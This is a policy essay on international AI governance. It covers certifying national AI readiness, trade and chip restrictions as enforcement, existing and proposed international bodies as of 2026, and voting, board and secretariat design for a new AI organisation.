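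Whoever grades states could use the grades for other purposes. In 2015 Reuters reported that the US officials who draft the trafficking grades had disagreed with US diplomats about 17 countries that year and won only three of the disputes. The World Bank had a similar problem with Doing Business, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments changed laws to climb the ranking. The World Bank abandoned it in 2021, after investigators found that staff, under pressure from managers, had altered data for several countries, including China.

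Kelley and Simmons, like Morse, counted laws. A rating can therefore probably get a state to create an incident office, but there is less reason to think it can make the office work well. This is another reason to base an AI rating on drills, which also leave a record that would be hard for a manager to alter.

An AI list would initially have less effect than FATF's lists, which influence financial flows because banks already have to assess the risks of each country they deal with. No comparable group of companies has to consider whether a state has an AI incident office. Insurers and cloud companies might come to use an AI list, but otherwise governments would have to impose the consequences themselves.

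### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would decide whether a state's rules and enforcement meet the common minimum, a process called jurisdictional certification. The organization would leave penalties to its members, which would pass laws that attach consequences to its decisions, much as some countries restrict airlines from states that fail aviation standards.

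Those laws would create conditional market access. Members would admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain had a certificate, and they could extend the rule to other goods made with AI. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips, models and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions. To stop a refused buyer from turning to another member, they could copy the "no undercut" policies of the groups that control exports of weapons technology, under which one member does not sell what another has refused.

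The organisation would not need a treaty to begin, since each member's power to restrict trade comes from its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest it could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups.

### Why members would enforce the rules

A state that punishes another normally harms itself too. In the ten-state example, suppose that when a member restricts trade with an uncertified state, the uncertified state loses 0.3 units a year and the member loses 0.1 because its companies have fewer suppliers. If one state quits and the other nine all restrict trade with it, it loses 2.7 units a year. That is more than the 2.2 it gains by dropping its safeguards, so quitting leaves it worse off.

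But each of the nine would rather save 0.1 units and leave the punishment to the others. If three of them stop punishing, the quitting state loses only 1.8 units and still gains overall by quitting. This is free riding again, this time on enforcement, and it explains why international penalties are so often weak.

Trager and colleagues propose solving this by making enforcement of the restrictions a condition of the certificate, after giving states some time to prepare. A member that stops enforcing then loses its own certificate and the other eight restrict its trade, so it saves 0.1 units but loses 2.4. Normally, states that want to punish another state have to organise to do so. Under this rule, enforcement continues by default, and states that want to end it have to organise a joint effort to change the rules.

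The remedy depends on a certifier that is willing to withdraw certificates. If a friendly government stops enforcing and the organisation ignores it, other governments will notice and stop too. Writing penalties into law in advance also takes more political will than making a promise, so requiring it may keep some states from joining.

### If a large market leaves

Real markets differ in size. Suppose one of the ten states is so large that an uncertified state loses 1.5 units from its restrictions, but only 0.15 from those of each of the nine smaller states. A small state would still lose 2.7 units by quitting, 1.5 from the large state and 1.2 from the other eight small ones, so it stays. If the large state leaves, a small state would lose at most 1.2 units by quitting, which is less than the 2.2 it would gain, so it leaves too. Each departure further reduces what the remaining states would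 lose by quitting.

The large state also has a reason to go first. It would lose 1.35 units from restrictions by all nine small states, again less than 2.2.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave, reducing the agreement to its weaker form, in which each state chooses whether to enforce, "if it survived at all". Members could slow these departures by requiring a year's notice. They could also agree that the restrictions begin only once jurisdictions with, say, two thirds of the world's spending on AI have joined. Small states would then not be left trying to punish a far larger one, but the restrictions might never begin.

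Another option is to start with a club of like-minded states. Trager and colleagues note that members would share information more readily and could start sooner, but other states would see the club's rules as less legitimate. A club also has less to withhold, so it works best if it includes at least one very large market.

### Whether trade law allows it

Most of the states concerned belong to the WTO, whose rules limit discrimination between trading partners but allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health and for a state's essential security interests. Trager and colleagues think that restrictions on AI could qualify. Judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. The aim should be easy to defend, but the contribution is harder to show,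 because a ban on imports does little for safety if anyone can evade it over the internet.

A trade dispute over shrimp is a useful precedent for jurisdictional certification. American law barred shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. American officials had in effect required other countries to adopt the American method, and had given some countries more time and negotiation than others. The United States then agreed to certify any programme that was comparably effective, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure in 2001.

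An AI certificate would be less open to legal challenge if it required a result and let each state choose the method than if it required states to copy a particular statute. Treating some states differently would need a good reason, such as a lack of resources, and any state in the same position would have to be able to claim the same treatment.

Winning a legal case may not settle the dispute. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a state that loses a case can appeal to a court that cannot hear it. If the case concerned national security, many governments would deny that judges had any right to decide it.

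### Software, chips and a few exporters

AI is harder to stop at a border than a shipment of shrimp, because much of it arrives as text over an ordinary internet connection and anyone can download the weights of an open model. Trager and colleagues concede that states would need better tools for controlling software. Their broadest rule, which covers goods made with uncertified AI, looks very hard to apply. A car contains thousands of parts from dozens of countries, and an inspector cannot tell from a door hinge which AI model an engineer used to design it.

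Governments have some power over companies that want paying customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. Many Italians looked for software that would hide their location, and determined users could still reach ChatGPT. But within a month OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check, and the authority let the service return. An import rule for AI would probably work in the same way, with some force against a company that sells to banks and hospitals but hardly any against a free model that people run on their own computers.

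European data protection law also shows how hard it is to exclude a dominant supplier. The European Commission can certify that another country protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send data there freely. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement for the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, because it found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Each time, companies relied on other legal routes while the two sides negotiated a new arrangement, and Europeans never lost access to the big American services. If the United States lost its certificate for AI, a country that depended on American models would find it just as difficult to ban them.

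Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. If those three governments blocked sales to an uncertified state, it would struggle to build a frontier model. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

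But the same concentration lets a few exporters control the penalty. They could hardly use it against the United States, and they may prefer to sell. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips in China in return for 25% of the revenue. An exporter that trades access for money cannot easily demand a safety certificate as well. Smugglers and companies that rent out computing power abroad weaken the controls further. A state that expects to lose its supply also has a strong reason to develop its own chips.

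The two restrictions also affect different states. Import bars hurt the few states that sell AI. A state that only buys AI would hardly notice them, but refusing to sell it chips or models would harm its hospitals and schools, even though a ministry was at fault. For such a state, Ho and colleagues suggest a more attractive incentive, speculating that countries might join an agreement to get access to frontier AI and a share of its benefits.

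### Monitoring companies for small states

A small state can also lose its certificate because it has nobody who can inspect a data centre. It could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, as Trager and colleagues propose, but it would still fail certification if it did not act on the reports.

The state would save the cost of building a technical agency, keeping it up to date as standards change, and protecting the secrets it collects. Specialists who work in many countries would also cost less per inspection than a separate team in each. Customers and foreign governments might trust the results more. Hans Blix made a similar point when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency. He compared its inspections with those of a lift company, and said that a sign saying the house's owner had checked the lift would be less convincing.

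The service would be most useful to a country that hosts large data centres but has few AI specialists of its own. Many of the poorest countries have neither developers nor large data centres, so they would gain more from help with readiness. In aviation, for example, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyzstan's officials on site after ICAO audited the country in 2016, and Kyrgyzstan resolved a significant safety concern.

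An organisation that monitors a country's companies and then decides whether to certify the country has a conflict of interest, because it is partly judging its own monitoring and would be embarrassed to report a poor inspection. Trager and colleagues assign certification and monitoring to separate branches, but both would answer to the same board. Outside experts chosen by other members should therefore do the certifying wherever the organisation has done the monitoring.

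### What would happen to the two offices

The two states that failed the drills could go through a procedure similar to FATF's. In January 2029 the body would publish their results, as the schedule requires, and offer both the same help: equipment, training and two experienced officials on loan for a year. It would impose no penalty during that year.

The first state would probably accept and pass. If it passed only while the foreign officials were there, the body could arrange for the state to share a neighbour's office. Restricting its trade would make no sense at any stage, because losing income would leave it with even less money for the office.

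The second state does not need the help. In January 2030 the body would put that state on a public list and make one demand, that the office be allowed to send a warning abroad without a minister's approval. If nothing changed by July, other members could stop their own ministries and public hospitals from buying the products of the company that the minister was protecting. This would be much easier to enforce than a general import ban, since governments know what they buy. It would also cost sales to a company that has access to the minister and could press for the change.

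This would work only if the company sells to foreign governments that can do without its model. If the model is the best available, several members will probably ask for an exemption almost immediately.

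## Which body could do it and whether the major powers would accept it

No existing organisation has both the United States and China as members, a mandate to set objectives for AI regulators, and the right to test whether states have met them. The UN includes both countries but has neither the mandate nor the right to test. Other bodies have more expertise or firmer rules, but none includes both of the countries where most frontier developers work.

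### What the existing bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members and a three-year mandate. The Assembly asked it for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and when the panel presented its first report in July 2026, its co-chairs declined to recommend any policies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. So the panel cannot set a minimum objective, but it could warn governments that one is out of date, for instance because developers now need far less computation to reach a dangerous ability.

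The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Governments use the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and compare practices, as the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains, and nothing they say there is binding. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

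The co-chairs of that session, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors. They must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A short list of readiness objectives could be one of those understandings, and this is probably the easiest way to recommend a common minimum to every state at once. But the Geneva co-chairs reported that states still disagree about which institutions AI governance needs. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes a built-in tension between the universal membership that gives the UN its legitimacy and the difficulty of getting so many states to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

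China has backed a second organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance, but mentions no inspections, deadlines or budget. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), bringing the total to at least 37.

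A week after WAICO was founded, participants at a Brookings Institution meeting said it was more about optics than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, Tanner and colleagues report. Three of the eight countries that signed later are African, so the criticism about African membership is now weaker.

The national AI safety institutes have the technical skill that the UN bodies lack. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network, according to digiworld.news' *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. China was not among them. The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods, and some can examine models before release. The American institute, for example, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic,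 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the institutes do not assess governments, and most are not regulators.

Three older organisations already ask states to do something about AI:

- UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. It has no legal force, but UNESCO's constitution obliges each member to put a new recommendation before its national authorities within a year, and members report on their progress every four years. UNESCO also helps governments to assess their own readiness. The United States leaves the organisation on 31 December 2026.
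- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. It collects national policies and has drawn up a common format for incident reports. Its main reporting scheme for advanced AI, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, takes voluntary reports from companies rather than states.
- The Council of Europe's convention would create legal duties. Each party must have a way to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, must name an effective oversight body, and must report within two years of joining. States can exempt national security. As the slow ratifications described earlier show, the convention still binds nobody.

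| Body | Members | What it asks of states | Who pays | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Nothing | The UN Secretariat, from existing resources | None |
| Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | To take part | The UN Secretariat, from existing resources | None |
| WAICO | At least 37 signatories | Nothing specific in public | Not public | United States, EU |
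| Network of testing institutes | Ten countries and the EU at Seoul | Joint tests and shared methods | Each government, for its own institute | China |
| UNESCO | More than 190 states | A report every four years | Members' dues | United States, from 2027 |
| OECD | 38 members, plus others that accept the AI principles | To follow the principles and share policies | Members' dues | China |
| Council of Europe convention | One ratification | Risk management, an oversight body and reports, once in force | Mostly the Council's 46 members | China; the United States signed but has not ratified |

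None of these bodies sends inspectors or runs drills. UNESCO comes closest to collecting self-reports on AI from nearly every state, and the OECD has used peer review for decades in other fields, such as foreign bribery.

### The proposals of September 2026

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call, mentioned earlier, for a new institution (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders want companies to accept evaluation by independent experts and mandatory tests before release. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification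 and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The request to governments is close to a common minimum, but it sets no dates. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison goes well beyond the text, because the IAEA has inspectors and a binding treaty, while the text only asks states to explore the idea.

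The call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore, so support extended beyond the West. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Those six include all the countries with the leading developers.

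Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an institution that would set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for networks. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan thought it too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He said any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models or the most money. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common legal framework. Neither man offered a text, a timetable or a list of duties.

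On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about the Nordic call (Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu*, 2026). Experts from interested states are now due to discuss possible international mechanisms (Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*). Guterres has welcomed the call (Hindustan Times), and a Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded it (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

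France had not signed in September, but on 9 November President Macron launched the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Nordic text as groundwork. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed at first, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accountability, and to sharing information and early warnings, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

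Two weeks later Macron put the number of signatories at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He argued that market access should be conditional on accepting the principles (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement contained neither a timetable nor penalties. Nobody has turned the principles into tests either, so a state could hardly lose market access for breaking one.

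Britain is taking a separate route. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker an agreement through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027 and which includes both the United States and China. In the meantime, Britain and Norway have agreed to work together on testing and to look for ways their initiatives can reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

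### What the United States has said and done

American officials have rejected international authority over AI in nearly every forum. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

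At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. To meet an objective that requires a legal duty to test before release, the administration would have to impose a duty it has just refused to create.

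Yet the United States joins smaller arrangements that it leads. In June it and 34 other countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which favours trusted collaboration, economic security and fair competition. Its Pax Silica initiative, on supply chains for chips and minerals, has 24 signatories. At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation notes that the United States has also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

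The United States does accept outside assessment in some fields. It opened its aviation oversight to ICAO's auditors and let FATF's evaluators grade its financial rules in public. In both cases, it had helped write the standards long before anyone assessed it against them, and it wanted other countries to meet them. An AI minimum with the same history might be easier to accept than one from a UN committee, though this is a guess about future governments more than about the current one.

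### What China has said and done

China has taken the opposite public position. It signed the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), which the United States refused to sign. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance, supports the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and calls for systems to test and evaluate risks. The plan also insists on respect for national sovereignty and differences in development.

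China could therefore accept a recommended minimum without changing its policy. It would find inspections harder to accept. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China lets the IAEA inspect only civilian facilities that China itself has listed, and the United States has a similar arrangement. Both would probably expect the same terms for AI.

It is also hard to tell how committed China is to a strong UN body. American opposition makes such a body unlikely, so China can endorse one with little risk of being bound by it. Participants at the Brookings meeting disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously yet, though they noted that categories from international safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction, already appear in Chinese law. One way to test China's commitment would be to propose something small, such as a drill in which a Chinese office and an American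 one each pass on an invented incident report.

### What other states want

Before the Geneva Dialogue, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as researchers and civil society organisations, ranked safety first.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because a government that has no one who can test a model will treat training and computers as the first step towards safety. But governments also disagree about what AI diplomacy is for. EJIL: Talk! identified universal access to the technology, along with the ability to govern it, as the one recurring theme in the Geneva statements that could produce commitments. The delegations differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, whereas the joint statement of China and the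 G77, a large group of developing countries, did not mention human rights. A common minimum that depends on human rights language would have trouble winning the votes of China and the G77.

Many governments also worry about losing access to American models. After Washington held up the release of an Anthropic model in the summer of 2026, several members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access. Some firms have turned to Chinese models because they are cheaper or easier to get.

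A poor country may therefore join an AI body mainly for what it receives. If the body offers only duties, WAICO can make a better offer, because China presents itself as helping countries build their own capacity. The UN supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, as WAM reports, and these could train the staff of incident offices. In a fair exchange, a state that agrees to a date for setting up its office would get a place for its staff at one of the centres before that date.

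Richer states without leading developers can pay for a regulator, but they fear that the United States and China will settle the rules between themselves. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants closer technical cooperation but has stressed that states may monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. An objective that lets each state choose how to meet it would suit Japan.

### The treaty that waits for nine states

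Governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. The negotiators set this condition to ensure that no country with the technology could stay out of the treaty. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

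Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. More than 170 states have ratified it, but it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. International inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site under the treaty until all nine ratify it.

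An AI treaty that could take effect only if the United States and China joined would let either country block it for everyone else. Replacing the named countries with a percentage threshold might not help. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that accounted for 55% of that group's emissions. Once the United States had refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which obtained European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization before ratifying. The problem is worse for AI. According to the UN panel's report, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. All other countries, including China, have only 25% between them, so any entry rule that requires more than a quarter of the world's AI computing power would give the United States a veto.

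The test-ban treaty's temporary secretariat has built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Willing states could set up a system for AI incident reports in the same way. They would only need to agree on a budget and a format.

### The minimum tax with an exemption

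In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. If a company's home country taxed its profits at less than 15%, other countries where it did business could collect the difference, so no state could protect its companies from the tax by staying out of the agreement. This design resembles the conditional market access described earlier.

The United States instead won an exemption from the two main international rules for groups with American parent companies. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to the exemption, and Congress dropped its plan. The wider group, by then 147 countries and jurisdictions, accepted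 the exemption in January 2026.

Dozens of countries still apply the minimum tax to other companies, and American groups must still pay the minimum taxes that many countries charge on profits made on their territory. One argument for the exemption was that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. But that tax lets a company average its income from different countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another.

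A similar exemption in AI would do more damage because American multinationals are a large part of the world economy, but most frontier developers are American. If the United States could ask for its own rules to count as equivalent, the body should agree only after the country passes the same tests as other states. The rules aren't equivalent if American offices fail the incident drills, but if they pass under voluntary rules, there is little reason to object to how they did it.

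### The shipping vote that changed

States can delay an international plan even when the rules give none of them a veto, as they did with the Net-Zero Framework for shipping emissions. In April 2025, 63 states supported the framework, but only 49 opposed the delay that October. China supported the framework in April and then voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus broke with the rest of the EU and abstained.

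The United States has a small merchant fleet, so it could not have blocked the plan with its share of the world's tonnage. It instead threatened tariffs, port taxes, visa restrictions for ships' crews, and sanctions on officials who promoted the policy. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed the plan for their own reasons, so the threats were not the only cause. The year's delay did not rescue the plan, as the weaker package of December 2026 shows.

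A secret ballot would protect small states from this kind of pressure, and the General Assembly already uses secret ballots for elections. But citizens could not find out how their own government voted on an AI rule. Smaller decisions may protect small states better, because a government is unlikely to threaten tariffs over the format of an incident report, but it might over a rule that costs its largest companies billions.

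### Votes

The shares of computing power make it possible to compare voting rules for AI. The table assumes that all 193 UN members belong to the body and vote.

| Rule for adopting an objective | Can the United States block it alone? | Can China block it alone? | Who else can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Yes | Yes | Any state |
| Two thirds of states | No | No | Any 65 states |
| Two thirds of states, with half of AI computing power | Yes | No | Any 65 states |
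| Two thirds of states, with more than 85% of AI computing power | Yes | Yes | Any 65 states |
| A majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of the rest | Only if very few states host them | Only if very few states host them | Half of either group |

China would not accept the third rule, which gives a veto to its rival alone. The fourth treats both countries alike, but only because someone chose the percentage to produce that result, and the result could change once another country built enough data centres. If governments want both countries to have a veto, they would do better to state this openly.

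Whether the United States and China should have a veto depends on the objective. For a rule on frontier models, a formal veto does less harm than it seems to, because both countries can ignore any rule they dislike and the other members can do little about it. The veto at least keeps both countries participating. For an objective such as having an official who answers warnings at night, neither country has a special claim to decide, and approval by two thirds of the states should be enough.

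Under the OECD's milder form of consensus, a member that abstains does not block a decision, but the decision does not apply to that member. Such a rule would have let Britain and the United States abstain from a text without preventing others from adopting it. It suits additive risks better than weakest-link risks, where the abstaining state may be the one whose compliance matters most.

### Seats for the most advanced states

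A body with 193 members also needs a smaller board for daily decisions. The IAEA's board has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing board gives 13 of them to the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology and to the most advanced state in each region those ten leave out. The full membership elects the other 22. The board decides most questions by simple majority, and no state has a veto. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Russia and China voted against.

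For AI, this would guarantee seats to the United States and China without letting either block a finding against itself. It would also guarantee Africa and Latin America at least one seat each, however far they are from the frontier. The hard part would be deciding which countries count as advanced. Ranking them by data centres would favour countries with cheap electricity, while ranking them by developers would favour countries with companies such as Mistral or Cohere. The outgoing board also chooses who fills the seats reserved for advanced countries, which gives its members a reason to define "advanced" in a way that includes themselves.

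ICAO's members elect all 36 states on its council, with 11 seats reserved for states of chief importance in air transport. This lets them deny a powerful state a seat, as they did to Russia in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine and seized leased aircraft, and again in 2025. An AI body that could do this to the United States or China would have more authority, but both countries would be less likely to join.

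The treaty's main text should not set the number of seats. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to enlarge the agency's board from 35 seats to 43, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect.

### An independent secretariat

The people who run the drills and publish the results need protection from the governments they assess. José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, had been trying to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have meant inspections there. The United States campaigned against him, and in April 2002 members voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his post back.

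A single long term for the head would help, because someone who cannot seek reappointment has less reason to please large members. It would also help to let members dismiss the head only for misconduct that outside judges have confirmed. The secretariat should publish drill results automatically on a fixed date, so no board can vote to hold them back.

Funding matters just as much. The UN caps any one country's share of its regular budget at 22%, but late payments by the United States still cause it serious problems. The World Health Organization had to cut staff and programmes after the United States, its largest donor, announced its departure. An AI body could avoid this by starting small. The checks described earlier would take about 14 people. At $200,000 each, plus about the same again for travel and equipment, they would cost about $5.6 million a year. The 20 countries behind the September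 call could cover this for $280,000 each, so the body would not depend on American or Chinese money. Testing frontier models and helping poor countries would cost far more.

The secretariat would also need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for AI companies or used to. It could borrow testers from the national institutes, as ICAO borrows auditors, and keep them off cases that involve their own country.

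### A small group first, or every state at once

A group of countries could start sooner than all states together, and the countries that joined the October meeting are the obvious candidates. They could adopt the readiness objectives in 2027, run the first drills on one another and publish the results. At worst, they would end up with better incident offices. Starting with every state would mean working through the Dialogue, where governments are more likely to agree on a text that all of them have weakened.

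The two approaches can run together because the existing groups overlap. Kazakhstan has signed the September call, helped to found WAICO and joined Pax Silica. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. If the small group wrote its objectives in neutral language, the Dialogue could recommend the same text to all UN members, and WAICO could use it in its training. States would then have the same objectives whichever group they worked through. A single secretariat would still have to run the drills, because separate examiners would soon grade by different standards.

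This would not work for the frontier objectives, because the starting group for those has to include both the United States and China, even if it includes almost no other countries.

The two governments are more likely to accept some objectives than others. They already deal with each other on AI incidents, so a shared definition and a contact available at any hour would be a modest next step. Each also has reasons to protect model weights from the other's spies, and could adopt the same security level without admitting inspectors. Both could accept registration if the objective required only that the government know of each frontier model before release, because the American voluntary arrangement might achieve that. A legal duty to test before release conflicts with American policy, and both governments would probably reject outside inspection of data centres.

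The founding states could leave a seat open for the United States without changing the tests it would have to meet. Governments will be tempted to offer it a permanent exemption in return for its signature, as they did with the minimum tax. But President Trump's term ends in January 2029, weeks after the first set of drills in the illustrative schedule, and his successor may take a different view.
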